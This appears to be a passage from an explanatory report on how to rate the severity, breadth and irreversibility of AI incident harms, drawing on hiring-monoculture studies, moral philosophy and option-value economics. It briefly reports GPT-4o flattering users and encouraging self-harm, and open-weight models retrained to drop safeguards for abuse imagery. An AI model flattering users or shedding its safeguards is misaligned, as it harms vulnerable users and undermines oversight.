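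The figure may understate how well the reviewers agreed. Few incidents cause ten types of harm, so most of the 100 ratings were probably "negligible". Kappa can be low when one rating dominates, even if raters usually agree. With only ten incidents, the estimate is also very uncertain. Still, it gives little reason to trust small differences between one person's ratings.

Disagreement seems to be greatest for intangible harms. Hoffmann and Frase found that their annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and more often disagreed about whether an intangible harm had occurred at all. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the game. Some people might call this a disappointment rather than a harm, while others might say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. People who disagree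 about whether a harm occurred are unlikely to agree on how severe it was.

Agreement about deaths doesn't guarantee consistent ratings either. In CSET's first edition, annotators recorded a loss of life in eight of the 100 incidents. By the definitions, any incident that causes a death should be rated at least "severe". But only six incidents are rated "severe", and at most one can be "critical", because the other published ratings account for 99 of the 100. At least one fatal incident must therefore be rated lower or marked "unclear".

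Raters disagree about severity partly because incident reports leave out details. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable, including about the extent and severity of harm. If no report mentions how many people lost money, two careful raters will guess differently, even with better definitions.

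Language models do about as well as the two reviewers, which is a modest standard. MIT says that the tracker agrees with expert consensus about as much as two independent experts agree with each other. In the June trial, several of the eight models tested scored above 0.31 on severity. The two comparisons aren't quite alike, because MIT compared the reviewers with each other before they discussed their ratings, but compared the models with the ratings the reviewers agreed on afterward. Discussion can remove one reviewer's mistakes and unusual interpretations, which may make the agreed ratings easier for a model to match. The trial also covered only ten types of harm, not the three that MIT has since added.

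A model that repeats its own answers more often does not necessarily agree more closely with reviewers. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its own answers 94% of the time across all five classification tasks, compared with 69% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku was among the models that agreed most closely with the reviewers on severity.

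In earlier checks, Mylius estimated that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents, and occasionally by much more. On a five-level scale, two levels separate minor harm from severe harm, which for financial loss could mean the difference between $10,000 and $100 million. Errors were more common in categories that rely on descriptions than in those that rely on numbers.

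MIT plans a study with more incidents. Until it has results, a one-level difference in severity is too small to justify treating one incident as worse than another, unless the reports contain a figure, such as a death toll, that clearly puts them on different sides of a threshold. For intangible harms, it would be sensible to have at least two people rate each incident separately and to publish all the ratings with reasons.

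## Breadth: counting who is affected

Breadth usually means the number of people affected. The glossary entry *Severe Human Rights Impact* in the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework defines scope as "the number of individuals that are or could be affected". But people also call a harm broad when it affects most of a group, when its victims live far apart, or when many institutions cause it. Which of two harms is broader can depend on which of these four measures is used.

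Suppose identity-checking software wrongly locks people out of their money for a week. In a valley of 1,000 people, the software misreads names in the local script. The bank, the post office, the credit union and the benefits office all use it, and 900 people lose access. In a country of 50 million, one national bank uses similar software, and 9,000 of its customers lose access.

| Quantity | Valley | Country | Where the harm is broader |
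|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people harmed | 900 | 9,000 | Country, by a factor of 10 |
| Share of the population harmed | 90% | 0.018% | Valley, by a factor of 5,000 |
| Geographic spread | One valley | Every region | Country |
| Institutions using the software | Four | One | Valley |

The number of victims determines most of the compensation bill. The share of people affected influences how well they cope, because one of the bank's customers can borrow from a neighbour, while in the valley most of the neighbours have no money either. Geographic spread affects whether a local council or a national regulator should respond. The number of institutions matters because the bank's customers can switch to a competitor, but people in the valley have no alternative.

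The share of people affected also depends on which group the rater measures against. The 9,000 customers are a tiny part of the country, but if nearly all of them were immigrants from one region, they could make up most of that community. Anyone who reports a share therefore has to name the group. The EU AI Act mentions disproportionate harm to a particular group as well as harm to many people.

Count and share can also rank groups differently in real data. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. They looked for adverse impact, which under US guidelines means that a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and that the gap is statistically significant. Asian applicants sent 115,317 applications to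 positions with adverse impact against their group, almost three times the 39,986 that Black applicants sent to positions with adverse impact against theirs. But those applications were 14.74% of all applications from Asian applicants and 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, so the problem is worse for Black applicants by share.

Those figures count exposure, since many of the applicants got a recommendation anyway. Bommasani and colleagues also estimated how many more applications would have succeeded if the software had recommended each group at the rate of the most selected one: 29,320 from Asian applicants and 11,513 from Black applicants. These numbers are much smaller than the exposure figures, though the groups rank in the same order. A breadth rating should state whether it counts people a system could have harmed or people it did harm.

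### One error, many decisions

A faulty model can harm more people than a prejudiced clerk can, because it makes the same mistake everywhere it is installed. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They note the common worry that some applicants could be "locked out of the market" if every employer or lender used the same one.

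Monoculture, in which many institutions use the same algorithm, doesn't necessarily increase the number of people harmed. Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of the same 1,000 applicants, for a total of 4,000 rejections. If they decide independently, about 994 people get at least one rejection, and probably nobody gets ten. If they share one algorithm, 400 people get ten rejections and the other 600 get none. Counting everyone with at least one rejection would make the monoculture look less harmful, even though it shuts 400 people out completely. The rater has to decide whether to count people rejected by any employer or only those rejected by all of them. Rejection by every employer is also more severe for each person, so the number of institutions using the algorithm affects severity as well as breadth.

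Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this concentration outcome homogenization. They measure it with a ratio:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed people independently

If two employers each reject half of all applicants, independent decisions would leave 25% with two rejections. If 40% actually get two, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 1.6. In tests on three datasets, systems that shared training data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended heavily on how it was adapted.

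Monoculture can harm employers too. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, using either their own evaluators or a shared, more accurate algorithm. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, the second firm has to take the next name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first hire. Its own evaluators would give it an independent chance to spot the best remaining candidate. At some levels of accuracy, both firms end up with worse hires on average than if neither had used the algorithm.

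### How often systems reject the same people

The pymetrics data show some of this in practice. Applicants played online games, and the vendor reused their results for later applications within 330 days. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. Bommasani and colleagues found that this was more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, rejection everywhere was about as common as would be expected if decisions were independent.

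Some employer could have wanted each of these applicants. When the vendor ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each one. However, applicants would have needed to apply to about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if rejections had been independent.

Switching to different language models may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies'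 models on 568 forecasting questions, although some models may have seen some of the answers in training.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent rankings the figure would be about 0.3%, and with one shared model it would be 75%. Some of the excluded applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

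Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, separated good reasons for agreement from bad ones more carefully. They gave ten models pairs of invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and changed names and graduation dates to signal race, gender and age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into a useful assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants by their qualifications, which probably explains most of the increase in agreement. But the rate of systemic exclusion, the share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected, rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. The new rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because post-training made most models less favourable to older applicants. All ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the figures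 may differ for the largest models.

### Does monoculture leave more people without jobs?

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm. A firm whose first choice has taken another job hires the runner-up. With different algorithms, a candidate whom every firm ranks second can still go without a job if each firm gets a different first choice. Whether monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole social group depends on how biased the available algorithms are, and Hedden and Raghavan find no assumption about that bias obviously more realistic than the others.

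Other work also suggests that monoculture can have benefits, or at least do limited harm. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the welfare loss in its own hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

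The argument about fixed numbers is convincing for a single round of hiring, and it means raters shouldn't count everyone a screening tool rejects as unemployed. But it doesn't apply where the number of victims has no fixed limit. A fraud detector can accuse 100 innocent people or 100,000, and it can accuse more if a second agency adopts it. Even in hiring, a ranking that stays the same from year to year could keep the same people out of work for much longer, which is worse for them than short spells of unemployment spread across different people.

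### Do small harms add up?

Counting victims helps set priorities only if more victims make a harm worse, which some philosophers deny. Suppose a company can fix only one of two faults this week. One will delay five million voice-assistant users by a minute each. The other, in a hospital's dosing software, will leave three patients paralysed.

Taurek (1977) argued in *Should the numbers count?* that the number of people affected doesn't matter in itself. Many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone, so nobody suffers the supposed total. If a rescuer could save either one stranger or five, Taurek would toss a coin to give each person an equal chance. Sanders describes the same reasoning applied to a choice between one person and ten billion. On this view, five million lost minutes give the company no more reason to fix the assistant than one lost minute would.

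It doesn't follow that the company must help the patients. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, points out that Taurek's reasoning permits more than Taurek admits. Taurek thinks that a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, and that a third party may do for the man whatever he may do for himself. A rescuer could therefore save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Parfit rejects this because a permission to favour oneself doesn't extend to favouring just anyone.

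Parfit also defends adding up suffering across people. Fifty headaches in one person's life can involve more suffering than one migraine, and he sees no reason why this should change when fifty people have one headache each. Taurek had suggested that saving the larger number fails to show equal concern for each person. Parfit replies that each person counts for one, which is "why more count for more".

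Parfit thinks the larger group should take priority when the harms are equal, but he leaves room for a different answer when they are unequal. Many small harms might together be the worse outcome, yet the person facing a grave harm might have the more urgent claim, perhaps because he would be the worst off. So the company could accept that the lost minutes add up and still help the patients first.

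T. M. Scanlon resists such sums more firmly. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes a case from his *What We Owe to Each Other*. Equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in a television transmitter room, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon would rescue him at once. Under his theory, a principle must be one that no individual could reasonably reject, and *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé 2019) explains that only concerns that bear directly on individuals count. No viewer has a complaint as serious as Jones's, and viewers can't combine theirs. By this reasoning, the patients would come first even if the assistant had a billion users.

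Comparing complaints one at a time makes it harder to explain why five deaths are worse than one. Zhang (2024) reports in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that Scanlon later wrote that he had been "under no illusion" that he had solved the problem. Scanlon's approach does explain why being excluded everywhere seems especially bad. Hedden and Raghavan describe an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on both Bommasani papers. The argument is that people shut out by a monoculture could reasonably reject it if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people.

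Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends the opposite conclusion, that enough headaches can outweigh a death. He argues that a large enough number of severe mutilations is worse than one death, a larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on through broken ankles and sprains to mild headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than one death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either deny transitivity or find a harm in the sequence so bad that no number of slightly lesser ones could outweigh it.

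He adds that most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one, and the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. Norcross argues that it makes no moral difference whether anyone can name the people who will die. This matters for AI because the victims in a forecast are usually unknown too. In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) objects that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption and that his analogy is dubious.

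Even someone who agrees with Norcross would probably help the patients here. Five million minutes of mild annoyance add up to about nine and a half years, while three people would live with paralysis for decades. But on Norcross's view, the assistant's users would have to come first if there were enough of them.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, takes a middle position and adds up only claims that are strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side. Many people facing permanent confinement to bed can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people facing a very minor harm can. The company would again help the patients first. Norcross's steps are awkward for this view because each injury seems close enough to the next to count, while a headache is too far from death, so someone has to decide how much weaker a claim can be and still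 count.

A breadth rating can leave this dispute open if it records how many people are harmed at each level of severity. Followers of Scanlon and of Norcross could both apply their views to a record that five million people lose a minute and three are paralysed, but neither could do so with a total of five million and three people affected.

### When headcounts hide minorities

Ranking harms by headcount puts small groups at a disadvantage, however badly a system treats them. A harm to every member of a minority of 20,000 would rank below a harm to 1% of a country of 50 million, which affects 500,000 people.

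Rates within groups remove this ceiling, since a harm to all 20,000 has a rate of 100%. But rates are unreliable for small groups, because one rejection in a group of four changes the rate by 25 percentage points. Bommasani and colleagues followed official guidance and left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race, so some of the smallest groups may not appear.

Combining too many decisions into one rate can also hide harm. Across all pymetrics positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of cases. They compare this to a tool that could look fair overall while recommending only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

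Weights can give small groups more influence on a combined score. Bommasani and colleagues' 2022 paper considers three schemes. Suppose every employer rejects 2% of a majority that makes up 95% of applicants, and 20% of a minority that makes up the other 5%:

- Weighting groups by size gives 2.9%, which looks close to the majority's experience.
- Weighting groups equally gives 11%.
- Counting only the worst-affected group gives 20%.

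The first scheme can hide what happens to the minority. The last ignores everyone else, so the score would stay at 20% even if the majority's rate rose from 2% to 19%. Equal weights avoid both extremes, but each member of the minority then counts 19 times as much as each member of the majority, which is hard to reconcile with Parfit's principle that each counts for one.

Group weights also don't always favour the worst off. A wealthy minority could have the highest rejection rate and the least need for work. Parfit's concern for the worst off is about how whole lives go, and under Voorhoeve's rule, as *On Limited Aggregation* sets it out, people who start from a lower level of well-being have a stronger claim. A rater applying either idea needs to know about victims' circumstances as well as their group.

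Under separate reporting, a company would publish the number and share of people harmed in each group and, for hiring, in each position, without combining them into one score. With enough comparisons, some gaps will appear by chance. Bommasani and colleagues found apparent adverse impact against Black applicants in 17.6% of positions before correcting for this, and in 10.6% afterwards. Published figures for very small groups might also identify individuals.

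Separate figures don't rank harms, so whoever sets priorities still has to choose weights. It is better to choose them at that stage and publish them with the original counts and rates, so that a group near the bottom of the list can check whether it ranks low because the harm is mild or because the group is small.

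## Irreversibility: whether a harm can be undone

A rater can know how badly each victim suffered and how many victims there were without knowing whether anyone can undo the harm. Irreversibility affects priorities because people can correct some mistakes later but can only prevent others.

### Why a harm might stay in place

People call harms irreversible for at least four different reasons, which call for different responses.

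| Kind | Example | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo it | A triage system sends a man home from hospital, and he dies | Protect the next patient |
| Undoing it costs a great deal | An AI agent scrambles a city's land register, and clerks rebuild it from paper deeds | Restore everything, if someone pays |
| Money can compensate for it but not undo it | A warehouse robot crushes a worker's hand | Pay her, treat her and apologise |
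| Institutions lock it in | Software puts a child in the wrong school stream, and the rules forbid transfers | Restore her place, once someone changes the rules |

A harm that could be undone at first can become irreversible if it isn't corrected in time. If a child stays in the wrong school stream until she leaves school, changing the rules afterwards will not give her the lessons she missed.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone has a full record of it, that person already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. The conditions are meant for AI agents that edit files and databases, but they also fit other harms.

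The land register could fail any of these conditions. If the paper deeds burned years ago, the clerks have nothing to copy from. If only a court can amend an entry, an owner may wait two years for a correction that takes a minute to type. And if a family has bought a house relying on a false entry, they could lose their home when the register is corrected. Waghmare and Sufi found a small version of this last problem in their tests, where restoring a saved copy of a file erased legitimate changes that someone had made since. A rater should therefore take into account any new harm that undoing the old one could cause.

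Compensation gives the victim something else without undoing the loss. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) counts a loss as irreparable when the available remedy is not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether the remedy is enough. In the Dutch benefits scandal, for example, outsiders can see from the awards how much each family received, but not whether a family that lost its home considers itself repaid.

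### Permanent is not the same as long

"Irreversible" can mean that a change can never be undone, or only that it cannot be undone within a period people care about. An extinct species cannot return on any timescale, whereas a melted glacier might return over thousands of years, too late for the people who depend on its water now. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found both meanings in 91 articles that relied on these terms, about three-quarters of which did not define them.

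The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has defined irreversibility in two ways. Its latest glossary calls a change irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that timescale. The previous glossary compared the recovery time with the time the change took to happen. That older definition would work poorly for AI, because software can stop a family's benefits in a second, and the harm would count as irreversible even if it were repaired within a day. The newer definition works better if the rater states the timescale and also counts repairs that people make, for example by writing "nobody can restore this within five years".

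How long a harm lasts is separate from whether it can be undone, and a harm can be long-lasting or irreversible without being both. Suppose a bank's software confuses a man with a namesake and charges him slightly too much interest on his mortgage for 15 years. He never notices the error or goes without anything because of it. When the bank finds the error, it refunds the money with interest, which puts him almost exactly where he would have been, so the harm is reversible even though it lasted 15 years.

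Suppose an airline's face-matching system wrongly bars a woman from flying for six hours, and she misses her mother's funeral. The airline lifts the ban that evening and flies her home for free, but the ban's main effect, that she missed the funeral, is irreversible even though the ban was short.

Some scales, such as Canada's levels for automated government decisions, combine duration and reversibility. This is convenient when the two go together, but such a scale would not fit the mortgage or funeral examples well.

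### Ranking categories by irreversibility

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) presents a taxonomy that does rate irreversibility, HARM66+. It sorts 66 harm types into 11 categories. Five cover harm to things outside the individual, such as ecosystems and infrastructure, and six cover harm to people. Khan and Prithula rank the categories from most to least irreversible and estimate how long the harms in each last. "Short" means temporary with a good chance of recovery, "medium" means one to ten years, and "long" means permanent or lasting for generations.

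| Rank | Category | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Environmental and ecological | Long |
| 2 | Physical infrastructure | Medium to long |
| 3 | Physical or medical | Short to long |
| 4 | Psychological and cognitive | Medium to long |
| 5 | Reputational or identity | Medium to long |
| 6 | Social, cultural and political | Medium to long |
| 7 | Digital and technological | Short to medium |
| 8 | Political, legal or expressional | Short to long |
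| 9 | Social or relational | Short to medium |
| 10 | Economic and corporate | Short to medium |
| 11 | Financial or occupational | Short to medium |

In Khan and Prithula's table, the durations are in a different order from the ranks, so readers have to match them using the adjacent notes. Reading straight across the rows would pair physical infrastructure with the duration meant for data breaches.

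The ranking is plausible as a rough guide to where irreversible harms are common. Extinct species do not come back, while courts can often order a company to repay what it took. But a single rating for a whole category does not show how much the cases within it vary. A delivery drone that crushes a flower bed harms plants, which belongs to the category ranked first, although the flowers grow back by summer. A man of 60 who loses his job over a false fraud alert and never works again suffers a permanent harm, yet it belongs to the category ranked last.

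The Dutch scandal doesn't fit the ranking well either. Its most irreversible harm was the separation of children from their parents. HARM66+ lists the loss of family bonds as a type of social or relational harm, a category that ranks ninth. It also puts carbon emissions and electronic waste under digital and technological harm, which ranks seventh, although some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

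Another problem is that some ranks depend on harms from other categories. Khan and Prithula describe infrastructure damage as partially reversible but expensive to repair, and say that loss of life can make it irreversible. But death is a physical harm, a category they rank one place lower. If a bridge collapses, engineers can rebuild it, and any deaths should count as physical harm.

Khan and Prithula rank economic and financial harms last because victims can recover through compensation, insurance, new jobs or welfare. This ranking also depends on treating compensation as reversal, which is reasonable for a stolen sum of money but less reasonable for a family that lost its home because it didn't have that money, even if the money is later returned.

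### What ethical theories make of reversibility

Khan and Prithula also describe how much weight 11 ethical theories give to reversibility. By their account, six give it substantial weight:

- Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on total well-being, because lasting harm adds up.
- The ethics of care, because some harms destroy trust for good.
- Rawlsian justice, which gives special attention to the least advantaged, because nothing can offset a permanent loss to them.
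- Environmental ethics, because extinction and ruined ecosystems are among its main concerns.
- Pragmatism, because people can correct a reversible mistake.
- Existentialist ethics, because a permanent harm becomes part of who the person responsible is.

How much reversibility matters in virtue ethics and social contract theory depends on the case. Deontology, which judges acts by whether they fulfil duties, gives it little weight, as do rights-based ethics and natural law theory. In Khan and Prithula's example, a utilitarian might accept logging if the forest will grow back, while a deontologist might oppose it either way because it breaches a duty to future people.

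The count of six theories out of 11 depends on which theories are listed, so it should not count as a majority vote. The low weights also mostly concern whether an act is wrong, not which harm to prevent first. Someone who thinks a false arrest and a wrongful execution both violate rights, and that no later remedy excuses either, can still spend a limited budget on preventing wrongful executions.

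According to Khan and Prithula, reversibility carries only minor weight in rights-based ethics, but a long denial of a right is worse than a short one. Duration therefore also needs its own rating, separate from reversibility.

### The value of being able to change course

Irreversibility makes a harm worse. It can also matter when the size of the harm stays the same, because people can't use what they learn later to reverse the decision.

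Arrow and Fisher made this argument about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry developed the same idea that year. In Arrow and Fisher's example, the authorities must decide whether to protect a redwood forest or open it to loggers, without knowing how valuable the forest will turn out to be. They can protect it now and still allow logging later, but logging it now rules out that choice. The expected benefits of logging should therefore be reduced to reflect the lost choice.

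For example, a company has an AI system that would earn 10 in each of two periods. The system has a 30% chance of being dangerous, in which case it will cause harm of 50 if it is running in period two. Everyone will learn the truth after period one, whether or not the company deploys the system.

| Choice | Period one | Period two, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy permanently | 10 | 10 − (30% × 50) = −5 | 5 |
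| Wait, then deploy only if safe | 0 | 70% × 10 = 7 | 7 |
| Deploy now, withdraw if dangerous | 10 | 70% × 10 = 7 | 17 |

The potential harm, 50, and the probability that the system is dangerous are the same in every row. Being able to withdraw the system in time is still worth 12, the difference between 17 and 5, because the company can act on what it learns.

If the company can't withdraw the system, it should wait. A simple cost-benefit test would miss this because it compares only permanent deployment, worth 5, with never deploying, worth 0. With these figures, permanent deployment is better than never deploying if the chance of danger is below 40%, but better than waiting only if the chance is below 25%. Between 25% and 40%, the test would favor deploying even though waiting is better.

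The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the term for what a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible choice in order to learn more. In this example the gain is 2, the difference in value between waiting and permanent deployment. The gain requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn. If the company would learn nothing by waiting, deploying in period two would be worth −5, so it would never deploy, and waiting would be worth 0.

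People often learn less by waiting than they hope. In the model of business investment in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a firm that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. It can find out at a limited cost by running a pilot. In the example, if a harmless pilot were the only way to learn the truth, the company should pay up to 2 for one.

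There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice, and it comes from environmental economics. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. By contrast, a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa found that giving up a year of learning cost them the equivalent of more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither result is much help in estimating the figure for AI, where the chance of harm and the speed of learning are both hard to estimate.

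The example also shows that a single irreversibility rating could confuse whether people can reverse the decision to deploy with whether they can reverse the harm. A hospital can switch off a dosing system in a minute, but that doesn't undo a death the system has already caused. Being able to switch it off quickly still makes the deployment much safer if the hospital can detect the danger before anyone dies, even though death itself is irreversible. A useful record would therefore rate both kinds of reversibility and note whether warning signs are likely to come before the harm.

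### Is every loss irreversible?

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give irreversible harms special treatment, since a label that fits every choice can't help anyone choose between them. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. Likewise, a hospital that waits a year before installing a cancer-screening system cannot go back and treat the patients whose tumours the system would have caught.

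Sunstein suggests treating irreversibility as a continuum, based on how much it would cost to reverse a change, and would reserve special precautions for large changes for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent but doesn't call for special precautions. On this reading, irreversibility makes a harm more serious, so a rater who already includes permanence in severity should not count it again.

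The option-value reading avoids the difficulty in another way, by comparing how much each choice leaves open. If the company waits, it permanently loses the 10 it could have earned in period one, and the total of 7 for waiting already reflects that. The theory doesn't always favour caution, however. If waiting also caused a permanent loss of 3, perhaps because patients went without treatment, its value would fall to 4, and permanent deployment would become the better choice.

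People have used the same theory to argue for opposite policies on climate change. The American judge Richard Posner argued that cutting emissions early gives us the option to slow global warming more cheaply later. Others replied that money spent on cleaner equipment is also gone for good, so governments should spend less until they know more. Both sides point to irreversible losses, so choosing between the policies requires comparing those losses. Sunstein favours earlier action because he thinks the permanent losses from climate change are larger.

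Sunstein's other conception of irreversibility is about uniqueness. When a species dies out, people lose something that they don't value in the way they value money, and no payment replaces it. The same could be true if a cloud service deleted the only recording of someone's dead father. Sunstein doesn't think this makes such things infinitely valuable, and he says it doesn't point to any particular policy. But it gives raters a good reason to note beside the score what the victim lost, since "irreversible" alone could describe the loss of the recording or the loss of a wisdom tooth.

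These replies succeed if irreversibility is a matter of degree, but they don't defend a yes-or-no label, because a determined critic could always tick "yes". People can compare ratings that specify who would have to do what to undo the harm, at what cost and within what period.

### Leaked personal data

Waghmare and Sufi classify data disclosure as beyond recovery even if the owner can delete the original message, because neither deleting it nor restoring a backup removes what readers already know. Khan and Prithula mention backups as a way to reverse some digital harms, but backups help only when data is lost. A hospital can use them to restore records that an attacker erased, but not to make records secret again after an attacker has published them.

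If a company exposes a file by mistake and reliable logs show that nobody opened it before the company secured it, the company can completely restore the earlier state. Access logs are therefore important evidence for an irreversibility rating.

Even after outsiders have copied a file, the consequences depend on what it contains:

- A customer can change a leaked password in a minute.
- Someone whose violent former partner learns her address may have to move house, which is possible but expensive.
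- A government could issue a new identity number almost as easily as a bank issues a new card, but its rules may forbid this.
- A patient can't replace a leaked diagnosis or genome. Compensation might help if she loses her job as a result, but her colleagues will still know.

Rating irreversibility can correct the odd result noted earlier, in which the survey's privacy scale ranked a leak of shoppers' email addresses above a leak of patients' HIV status. The shoppers can filter junk mail or open new accounts, but the patients have no such remedy, so the leak of HIV status would rate higher on irreversibility.

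### Released model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model through an online service. Others publish the weights for anyone to download.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show why reversibility matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran as a service. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can stop distributing a model, which makes it harder to find, but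 it cannot reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they have.

In the earlier example, a service that the company can withdraw resembles the choice worth 17, and published weights resemble permanent deployment, worth 5. Rolling back GPT-4o ended the faulty version, but it could not undo any injury that a user had already suffered. Publishing weights is irreversible but isn't itself a harm, and it causes no irreversible harm if the model never becomes dangerous.

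Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Users can remove safety filters that run alongside an open model, and can retrain the model itself to drop its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers also can no longer see how people use the model, which makes misuse harder to prevent and remedy. A developer may therefore be unable to withdraw a dangerous model and slow to find out that it is dangerous.

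The permanence of a release can be a benefit too. Researchers who have downloaded a model can keep studying it and repeating their experiments, even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind. Casper and colleagues count wider research and less concentrated power among the advantages of open models. A developer that withholds its weights for a year deprives people of a year of that research, and releasing the weights later doesn't undo the loss.

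Delaying the release of a model's weights can give its developer time to learn more about the risks. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months, so a developer can often watch how people misuse a closed model with similar abilities before it publishes its own. They also discuss staged release, in which a developer gives people partial access first, watches for unexpected uses, and can then change its safeguards or its plans. This keeps the decision open only if the developer is willing to cancel the full release when the early results are bad. Being able to cancel is also less useful if a competitor is about to publish an equally dangerous model, because cancelling would then delay the harm by only a few weeks.

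## Catastrophic potential: a separate axis or the far end of the others

Catastrophic potential is the chance of an outcome that is very severe, affects nearly everyone and can never be undone. Such an outcome is at the far end of all three magnitude axes (severity, breadth and irreversibility), but none of them records how likely it is. A scheme that rates all three may therefore still need a separate field for catastrophic potential.

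### Bostrom's grid

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people are at risk), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope could be personal, local or global, and intensity either endurable or terminal, which gives six categories. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples their lives for good, for example through permanent brain damage or life in prison. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

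By this test, a conventional world war or a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years would be endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover. Either could still be terminal for the people it persecuted, and Bostrom adds that endurable doesn't mean acceptable.

Ageing didn't fit well into the six cells of Bostrom's grid. It kills everyone who lives long enough, so it seems both global and terminal, yet humanity continues because people have children. *A New Typology of Risks*, an article from the technology-ethics institute IEET, says Bostrom enlarged the grid because harm to every living person is different from harm to the whole line of descent. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom's 2013 paper, added two levels of scope, trans-generational for harms that affect many generations and pan-generational for harms that affect all or almost all future generations. It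 also added a severity level for harms that people barely notice.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | One more car in traffic | Recession in one country | Genocide |
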